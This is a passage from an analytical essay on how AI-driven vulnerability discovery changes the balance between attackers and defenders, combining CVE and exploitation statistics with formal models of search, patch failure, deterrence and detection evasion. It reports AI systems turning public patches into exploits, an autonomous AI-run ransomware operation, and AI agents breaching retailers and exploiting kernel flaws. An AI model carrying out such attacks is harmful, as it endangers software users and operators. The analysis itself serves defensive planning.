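Automated patching suggests that repair can grow quickly too. In its *Daybreak* announcement, OpenAI agrees that patching is now the bottleneck, but reports that its Codex Security service had automatically judged more than 500,000 findings to be fixed between March and June 2026, and that people had marked another 70,000 as fixed. These findings are in customers' code and may be much less serious than CVEs. OpenAI doesn't give the total number of findings, so the share fixed is unknown. Lbath and colleagues also cite OpenAI's Defense Factory, a patching system for partners, which had to undo only 0.53% of its fixes.

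Open-source maintainers have begun to see a similar change. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, the BPF part of the Linux kernel received more AI-written fixes than AI bug reports. A tool called Sashiko now reviews every patch on the kernel's mailing list. Torvalds says it often finds problems, though some of its reviews are poor.

The low shares are compatible with these successes because a company searching its own code can assign staff to the results, merge the patches and set the release date. In 2026, CVE records from vendors and projects for their own software rose by a factor of 2.8, while those from third parties rose by a factor of 1.6. An outsider searching a volunteer project probably gets a much lower return from spending another dollar on discovery than from spending it on reproducing a flaw and providing a tested patch.

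### A fix can lead attackers to the flaw

A patch protects the users who install it, but it also reveals the flaw to anyone who examines it. Lbath and colleagues cite demonstrations in which Mythos Preview turned public patches for browser engines into exploits within hours. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases using information that was public when each came out.

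Hiding the purpose of a patch gives limited protection. Techzine reports that Linux developers fixed the Dirty Frag flaw without announcing that it was a security problem. A third party worked out what the change did, and the flaw's discoverer had to publish earlier than planned. An attacker who starts from the patch still has to develop an exploit but avoids most of the search for the flaw.

Even a rumour about where a flaw lies could save an attacker money. OpenAI's kernel run cost about $241 for each of the 5,034 areas it examined, or $1.2 million in total. At that rate, a rumour that placed a flaw in one of 50 areas would cut the cost of the search to about $12,000. If the rumour were true, it would also remove the risk of paying for a search when there was nothing to find.

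Other people may find the flaw without any hint. An older estimate by the research organisation RAND found that others rediscovered only about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. At that rate, others would rediscover about 14 of 948 during a 90-day period of secrecy. In OpenAI's case, 299 were being discussed publicly by the end of the ten-day project. The two groups of flaws are not comparable, and some of the 299 may have been public before OpenAI found them, but the gap is very large.

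In October 2026, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. This gives defenders less time to develop and install a fix after a bug is found.

### More attacks, unchanged medians

Until mid-2026, attackers seem to have used AI mostly to work faster. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviewed misuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers used language models to gather information, write malware and deceive people, but rarely for new kinds of attack. JadePuffer, the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself, appeared in July 2026.

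Reports since September describe a larger change. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

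Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI. Lbath and colleagues also cite a September report from Gambit Security on agents that broke into hundreds of online retailers for $25 a target. That is about a fiftieth of what OpenAI paid for each kernel vulnerability, so these attackers probably relied on weaknesses that were easy to find.

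These reports are compatible with the unchanged medians, partly because of timing. For 2026, Lbath and colleagues used attack data only for CVE records published up to mid-July, to allow time for each flaw to be added to CISA's catalogue. An increase that began in September could hardly appear in those data.

The median also measures delay rather than the number of attacks. It would stay the same if attackers hit eight times as many victims but still began two to five days after a flaw became public. CISA lists each flaw once, however many break-ins it led to. The comparison leaves out flaws that CISA listed more than 90 days after their record, as well as stolen passwords and other attacks that need no vulnerability. The median was already typically two to five days in 2022, so it has little room to fall.

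The apparent trend also depends on the measure. The security company Mandiant reports that the mean time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 is minus 7 days, meaning that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch. Most of that fall came before AI agents were finding flaws in real software. By contrast, public exploit code appeared slightly later in 2026 than in earlier years.

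A median for repairs can hide a growing backlog in the same way. The team that repairs 100 flaws a month out of 200 reports could fix the most serious 100 within 90 days each. Its median would stay within 90 days while 1,200 other reports piled up over a year, because the median counts only flaws that were fixed. Lbath and colleagues leave both main explanations open. Defenders may have handled more findings at the old speed, or attackers may not yet have used AI on a scale that the records capture.

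### Why the records give no rate of return

Measuring the return to compute requires knowing both the result and how much compute was used to get it. CVE records contain only the result. They omit the tokens used to make a discovery and every search that found nothing. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records in each quarter name an AI system as the finder. Most records name no tool, so the true share found by AI is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

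Among records that name a finder, the number of distinct finders grew 2.6-fold in 2026 while the number of records grew 2.1-fold, so the average finder was credited with about a fifth fewer flaws. First-time finders received 70% of the credits. This pattern is more consistent with cheap tools bringing in many new searchers than with established searchers buying longer runs.

The attack records are no better for this purpose. They contain only attacks that somebody noticed, and they almost never include the cost of an attack. Sometimes the attacker was not a criminal. For example, Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* that CISA added two flaws to its catalogue after OpenAI's own agents exploited them.

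Very different returns could therefore produce the same roughly 2.3-fold rise in CVE records. If models had stayed the same and discoveries grew with the square root of spending, searchers would have had to spend about five times as much. The same rise would also have occurred if spending had stayed the same and models had found 2.3 times as many flaws per dollar.

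## How much defensive compute offsets attacking compute

Breunig argues that defenders must outspend attackers but doesn't say by how much. Even if both sides use the same model and find bugs at the same rate, a defender who only matches the attacker's budget can leave many bugs for the attacker to find. The lead a defender needs depends mainly on how many bugs the program has and how often the two sides find the same ones. If patches often fail, no lead in compute is large enough to offset the attacker's compute.

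### Two searchers, one curve

In the search model for one side, a search of size B finds a given bug with probability 1 − exp(−λB), and there are c bugs per unit of ln λ. Now suppose a defender spends D and patches every bug found, and an attacker then spends A using the same method. A bug is useful to the attacker only if the defender missed it and the attacker finds it. The probability of both is

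exp(−λD) × [1 − exp(−λA)] = exp(−λD) − exp(−λ(A + D)).

The last term is the chance that a single search of size A + D would miss the bug. The attacker's expected number of bugs is therefore the number that a search of size A + D would find, minus the number that the defender has already found. The earlier formula gives both numbers, and everything in it except the budgets cancels:

c·ln(A + D) − c·ln(D) = c·ln(1 + A/D).

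This is an illustration, not an estimate for any real program. With ten bugs per doubling of difficulty, as before, c is about 14.4.

| Defender's spending relative to attacker's | Bugs left for the attacker to find | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 3 to 1 | 4.2 | 98% |
| 10 to 1 | 1.4 | 75% |
| 30 to 1 | 0.47 | 38% |
| 100 to 1 | 0.14 | 13% |
| 144 to 1 | 0.1 | 10% |

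(The last column assumes that the bugs fall at random along the difficulty scale, so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−expected number).)

Although the two sides have identical curves, a dollar of defence offsets a dollar of attack only when both spend the same amount, and the attacker then expects to find ten bugs. The result depends only on A/D, so a defender who wants to hold the risk steady has to keep spending the same multiple of the attacker's budget. A defender who outspends the attacker tenfold therefore has to add ten dollars for each extra dollar of attack, and one who wants to hold the attacker to 0.1 expected bugs has to add 144 dollars.

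In the toy example with a single flaw, the exchange ratio fell as the attacker used more compute. It doesn't fall here, because an attacker with more compute can always find slightly harder bugs.

The compute lead a defender needs is roughly proportional to the number of bugs. With one bug per doubling instead of ten, equal compute leaves one bug, and the defender needs 14 times the attacker's compute to reduce that to 0.1. Removing nine tenths of the bugs at every level of difficulty therefore helps the defender about as much as ten times the compute. Moving to a safer programming language might achieve this for memory errors.

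### When both sides spend more

The formula assumes that harder bugs never run out, but the example program has only about 199 bugs. The expected cost of finding each one ranges from $100 to $100 million. If the attacker and defender have equal budgets, the number of bugs left for the attacker changes with the size of those budgets.

| Each side's budget | Bugs left for the attacker to find |
|---|---|
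| $10 | 1.3 |
| $100 | 7.5 |
| $1,000 | 10 |
| $1 million | 9.9 |
| $10 million | 8.7 |
| $100 million | 2.5 |
| $300 million | 0.2 |

The number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds first stays close to ten over a thousandfold increase in both sides' compute budgets. It is lower when budgets are tiny, because neither side finds much, and when they are very large, because the defender finds nearly everything first.

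Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, described this rise and fall and called it offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their model is simpler. A program has N vulnerabilities, and each unit of effort finds one until none are left. The two sides' finds are unrelated, and no new vulnerabilities appear. As long as neither side has found everything, the attacker's expected number of zero-days (flaws that the defender doesn't know about) is

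A × (N − D)/N.

With ten vulnerabilities, this is 0.9 when each side puts in one unit of effort, 2.5 when each puts in five, and zero when each puts in ten.

They also divide the defender's effort by the smallest attacking effort that achieves a chosen level of success, which gives a measure close to the exchange ratio. If success means one expected zero-day in a program with ten vulnerabilities, the measure is 1.6 when the defender puts in two units of effort, 2.5 at five units and 0.9 at nine. A defender who has found half the bugs therefore needs 2.5 units for each unit of attack, while one who has found nearly all of them needs less than one.

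When the defender has a large lead, the total amount of searching matters as well as the ratio of the defender's effort to the attacker's. If the defender always puts in ten times the attacker's effort searching for 199 vulnerabilities, the attacker can expect at most about five zero-days. The number peaks when the defender has found half the vulnerabilities and falls to zero once the defender has found them all. But in the log-even model, a tenfold lead leaves the attacker about 1.4 bugs over a wide range of budgets.

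Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the rise and fall still occurs when they allow for overlapping finds and diminishing returns. But they didn't fit the model to data, so we can't tell from it where real software lies on the curve. They consider the short-term effect of automated discovery ambiguous, and expect automation to favour defence decisively only if defenders can find a large majority of their vulnerabilities faster than new ones appear.

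New code can keep the pool of vulnerabilities from ever emptying. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves a related result for defences that protect AI systems against hostile inputs. If there are N possible attacks, and each round of testing has at least a chance ε of finding any given attack that remains, then ln(N/δ)/ε rounds are enough to remove them all with probability 1 − δ. With 199 attacks and a 1% chance per round, about 830 rounds are enough for a 95% probability. The proof assumes that every repair works and lasts. If the set of possible attacks keeps growing, the defender eventually fixes each one, but some may still be open at any given time.

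### Better tools, exploit costs and head starts

Budgets in dollars can hide differences in what each side gets for its money. If the defender's tools find every bug m times as fast per dollar, the attacker's expected number of bugs becomes

c·ln(1 + A/(mD)).

A company that keeps its source code private might have such an advantage over outsiders, who have to work from the finished program. If m is ten and both sides spend the same, the attacker expects 1.4 bugs instead of ten. Maintainers of open-source software don't have this advantage, because attackers can read the same code.

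A better model has the same effect whichever side has it. If both sides spend the same, the attacker expects about 35 bugs when its model is ten times as efficient as the defender's, and 1.4 when the defender has that advantage. Early access to a new model can therefore make this much difference. These figures assume that the better model speeds up every find equally, which the tests on real models only partly support.

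Attackers also have to pay to develop exploits, which leaves less of their budget for searching. If exploit development takes half the money, equal total budgets leave 5.8 bugs instead of ten. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of more than 200 exploits, found that people took a median of 22 days to develop a working exploit once they had an exploitable vulnerability. AI agents have made this step much faster and cheaper, so defenders can now rely less on its cost to limit attackers' searching.

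The defender also has work to do beyond searching. If checking and repair take two thirds of the defender's budget while writing exploits takes half of the attacker's, equal total budgets leave about 13 bugs. A defender whose staff review patches as part of their normal work would do better.

The model also assumes that the defender finishes searching before the attacker starts. If both start at once and spend at steady rates, the attacker is first to any bug that is found with probability A/(A + D). Suppose the defender spends $1 million and the attacker $100,000. Together they find about 142 bugs, and the attacker finds about 13 of them first. The defender finds all but 1.4 of those 13 by the end, but the attacker could have exploited each one in the meantime. The defender can avoid this race by searching code before releasing it.

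### When patches fail

So far every bug the defender finds has disappeared. Suppose instead that a share f of patches fail, and that nobody notices. If U is the number of bugs the attacker would find in code that nobody had hardened, the expected number is now

(1 − f) × c·ln(1 + A/D) + f × U.

An attacker who spends $100,000 would find 108 bugs in the untouched example program. The table shows how many of them remain after the defender's work.

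| Defender's lead | No patches fail | 1% fail | 5% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 10 | 11 | 14.9 |
| 10 to 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 to 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.1 | 5.4 |

With a tenfold lead and a 5% failure rate, failed patches account for about five of the 6.7 bugs. Using ten times as much compute for discovery reduces the total only to 5.5, while halving the failure rate reduces it to 4.0. A large lead in compute therefore helps little unless patches are very reliable.

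Compute can also make repairs more reliable. If the defender attacks each patched program again and catches 95% of the bad patches, the failure rate drops from 5% to 0.25%, which leaves about 0.3 bugs from failed patches. A second check by the same model may miss the same mistakes, so the improvement could be much smaller.

A patch doesn't protect users until they install it, so slow installation limits how much defenders gain from finding vulnerabilities first, even if maintainers fix every bug.

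Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a flaw known to both sides is useless to the attacker, which is true only if the repair works and reaches the user. In their missile defence example, each interceptor may miss, so if both sides fire more missiles in the same proportion, more get through. Similarly, if a fixed share of patches fail, the attacker gains when both sides' budgets grow in proportion, until there are no more bugs to find.

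### How often do two searchers find the same flaw?

The formula also assumes that each bug is equally easy for both sides to find, so each side finds a large share of the bugs the other finds. If both sides spend $100,000 on the example program, each finds 108 bugs and about 98 of them are the same, an overlap of 91%.

The defender would do much worse if how hard a bug is for the attacker to find were unrelated to how hard it is for the defender. A defender who spends $1 million finds about 71% of all the bugs. An attacker who spends $100,000 would find 108 bugs, and the defender would have missed about 32 of them, compared with 1.4 when both find the same bugs easy. To reduce that to 1.4, the defender would have to spend about $113 million, more than a thousand times the attacker's budget.

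Before AI agents, most measured overlap between the vulnerabilities that different parties found was low. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 records of vulnerabilities, mostly of high or critical severity, and counted how many had reports from at least two parties.

| Software | Records | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
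| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 12.7% |

These rates probably understate overlap, because people have little reason to report a flaw after its patch comes out. More than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Records are also incomplete. Two groups found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, but the project credits only one. But researchers watch each other's work, so some finds may not have been independent.

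Ablon and Bogart's RAND study found a lower rediscovery rate, about 5.7% a year, for a private stock of zero-days. CyberScoop gives their rates as 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. Herr and colleagues dispute that the rate is so low, but the two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart compared a private collection, chosen to resemble a government's arsenal, with the vulnerabilities that became public, while Herr and colleagues counted cases in which any two parties reported the same flaw to its maker.

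In a third estimate, from a market model by Katie Moussouris, attackers' and defenders' bugs overlapped by 9% in young software and 0.8% in mature products, according to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*.

Low overlap between the bugs attackers and defenders find can mean that different bugs are easy for each side, or only that both sides have searched a little. Suppose a program has 1,000 equally difficult flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find 50 independently. On average they share 2.5, or 5% of what each has found. If each finds 800, they share an average of 640, or 80%.

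A secret stock of zero-days is also a selected group, because it contains only flaws that everyone else has missed so far. In the two-sided formula, when A is much smaller than D, the number of such flaws is nearly proportional to 1/D. A 6% increase in everyone else's total searching would remove about 5.7% of the stock, which matches RAND's annual rate. A tenfold increase would remove about 90%. If AI increases defensive searching that much, past rates could greatly understate how quickly an attacker's stock shrinks.

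*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay, makes a similar argument. Before AI, people could search only a small part of the world's software, so attackers and defenders rarely found the same flaws. AI makes it possible to search most of it. The essay suggests that attackers and defenders who review the same code with the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, although attackers can deliberately look where defenders haven't. Attackers using fuzzers, for example, concentrated on code they knew nobody had fuzzed.

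Results from AI searches suggest more overlap, at least when the tools are the same. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, two runs of one model shared 35% to 83% of their combined findings, or 52% to 91% of each run's findings if both runs had the same number. In OpenAI's Linux search, 32% of the vulnerabilities were under public discussion by the end of the project.

The next table applies these overlaps to the attacker who finds 108 bugs in untouched code, on the assumption that the defender fixes every bug that both sides find.

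| Where the overlap comes from | Overlap | Bugs left out of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's private stock, after one year | 5.7% | 102 |
| Chrome reports | 10.8% | 96 |
| Android reports | 21.9% | 84 |
| OpenAI's Linux finds under public discussion | 32% | 74 |
| Two runs of one AI model, lowest | 52% | 52 |
| Two runs of one AI model, highest | 91% | 10 |

The rows are not directly comparable because overlap depends on both how much each side searched and how similar their methods were. The highest overlap matches what the shared-curve model gives for equal spending. A defender facing agents with a different model or harness should expect less overlap, and searching with several models is one way to raise it.

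The essay also estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier methods, found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. OpenAI's later search of the Linux kernel, which Mythos Preview had also scanned, gives a reason to doubt that estimate for the kernel. If the 948 vulnerabilities OpenAI found were the remaining 20% to 30%, earlier searches must have found about 2,200 to 3,800 in the same areas, which contain only 7% of the kernel's code. The comparison is rough, because some of the 948 may have been known but not yet fixed, and Mythos Preview may not have covered all those areas. The essay calls its estimate a best guess and predicts that more advanced models will keep finding some kinds of flaw, such as those that depend on the exact timing of events.

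### Making an attack unprofitable

A defender may not need to find every flaw if an attack costs more than it earns. The break-even values for smart contracts are based on the same idea, but they are calculated from a fixed chance that each side finds a flaw first. Majumdar and Chavan instead model a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits first and the attacker chooses how hard to search after seeing the defences.

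The defender chooses a discovery rate m and a repair rate μ, which determines how quickly a successful attack ends. The attacker chooses search effort a, which costs c_A per unit and finds the flaw at rate ra. The attacker wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m), then earns v per unit of time until the repair, which takes 1/μ on average. The expected profit is

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c_A·a.

When a is close to zero, one more unit of effort earns vr/(mμ) and costs c_A. Later units earn less, because each adds less to the chance of winning. If even the first bit of effort loses money, the attacker therefore does best not to search. This happens when

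mμ ≥ vr/c_A.

In the paper's main example, the threshold is 4 and both rates start at 1. The attacker initially wins half the races. The defender can deter the attack by raising either rate to 4, or both to 2.

Deterrence is cheaper than it looks from the discovery race alone, because improvements in discovery and repair multiply. Suppose each costs 1 per unit and their product must reach 4 to deter attacks. The defender can then buy two units of each, for a total cost of 4. If attacks become ten times cheaper, the threshold rises to 40, which the defender can meet with about 6.3 units of each, at a total cost of about 12.6. Defensive spending therefore rises only about threefold.

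If compute becomes ten times cheaper for both sides and the cost of repair doesn't change, the cheapest deterrent is 20 units of discovery and 2 of repair. The total cost is still 4, but the defender must do ten times as much searching. This result is more hopeful than the log-even model's, but it requires maintainers to handle whatever the extra searching turns up.

A defender with a large lead could reach the threshold, if the attacker notices the defences and cares about the cost. Hostile AI agents might run on stolen computers, which would bring c_A close to zero and push the threshold beyond any budget. The outcome would then depend on who finds each flaw first. A defender who finds flaws ten times as fast as the agents would still lose that race about 9% of the time, and would need fast repairs to limit the damage.

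Faster repair can reduce the time a defender spends under attack even when it doesn't change the chance of an attack. In one of the paper's examples, a defender who can speed up repair chooses a discovery rate of 1.21 and a repair rate of 2.30. A defender who can't speed up repair chooses a discovery rate of 2.78 instead. Both have a 58% chance of being attacked, but the expected time under attack is 0.25 units with faster repair and 0.58 without it.

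Deterrence may also cost more than the damage it prevents. In the main example, deterrence is the defender's best choice only if a unit of discovery costs 1 or less, or a unit of repair costs 0.25 or less. Majumdar and Chavan call their parameters "illustrative rather than calibrated to empirical attack data", so a real defender could not use these thresholds. The game also covers one flaw at a time, whereas an agent searching a whole program can profit from any flaw it finds.

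### Defences that attackers learn to evade

A bug stays fixed if the patch is good, but an intrusion detection system can become less effective as attackers learn how it works. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models this difference. In the model, attackers' spending on AI strengthens their attacks and also weakens existing defences. The second effect, which gives the paper its title, grows with the amount of defence to evade.

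The probability of a breach in the model is

q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)].

Here q₀ is the probability before either side uses AI, h is the strength of the attacks, d is the amount of defensive AI, and s is the quality of the warning signals it receives. δ is the effectiveness of the defence, which falls as the attacker invests more.

Bono's "arms race ratio" compares how much one more unit of attack raises this probability with how much one more unit of defence lowers it. It is an exchange ratio for small changes, measured in units of AI deployment rather than dollars. In the two-sided search model, the same calculation gives D/A. The ratio rises as the defender invests more. For example, suppose the attacker's first unit of AI would strengthen attacks by 50% and cut the defence's effectiveness at a rate of 50% per unit, and that δs is 1. Before the attacker has invested anything, the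 ratio is 0.5 + d. It favours the defender until d reaches 0.5, where it is one to one, and it is 3.5 when d is 3.

A defender with a large compute lead would therefore gain less and less from adding detection. Using the same compute to find and fix flaws might be better, because an attacker can't wear down a correct patch in this way. Bono agrees that defenders can reduce the problem by attacking their own systems, but argues they can't eliminate it, because they have to make changes safely while attackers can adapt immediately.

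The paper's main claim is about organisations with many attack surfaces, or separate places where an attacker might get in. "Correlation" here means that a warning from one surface helps detect attacks on another. It doesn't refer to the overlap between two sides' bug finds. Let N be the number of surfaces and γ the degree of correlation, from zero to one. If the defender's capacity to process signals is fixed and divides equally among the surfaces, the ratio before either side invests is

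αN / [δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))],

where α is the strength that the attacker's first unit of AI adds, and δ₀ is the defence's initial effectiveness.

If the ratio for one surface is 0.5, then the ratio for ten surfaces is 5 when the correlation γ is zero, 2.6 when γ is 0.1 and 0.9 when γ is 0.5. With full correlation, it is 0.5 for any number of surfaces. This last result follows from the assumption that full correlation gives every surface all of the defender's signal capacity. Bono doesn't estimate how much correlation real organisations have or what it would cost to produce.

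A large compute lead could weaken the problem in another way. Dividing capacity among surfaces makes most sense when human analysts are the bottleneck. If agents can process the signals, and the defender can run enough of them for every surface, adding surfaces need not reduce the attention each one gets. Sharing signals would still help, but having many surfaces would be less of a disadvantage.

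Bono also argues that private defence can push attackers towards other victims, so organisations may spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on sharing warnings. This is an argument by analogy, because the formal model has only one defender and can't prove it. The argument also applies less to flaws in shared software. When a company with plenty of compute finds and fixes a bug in Linux, everyone who installs the patch benefits, including organisations that couldn't have paid for the search.
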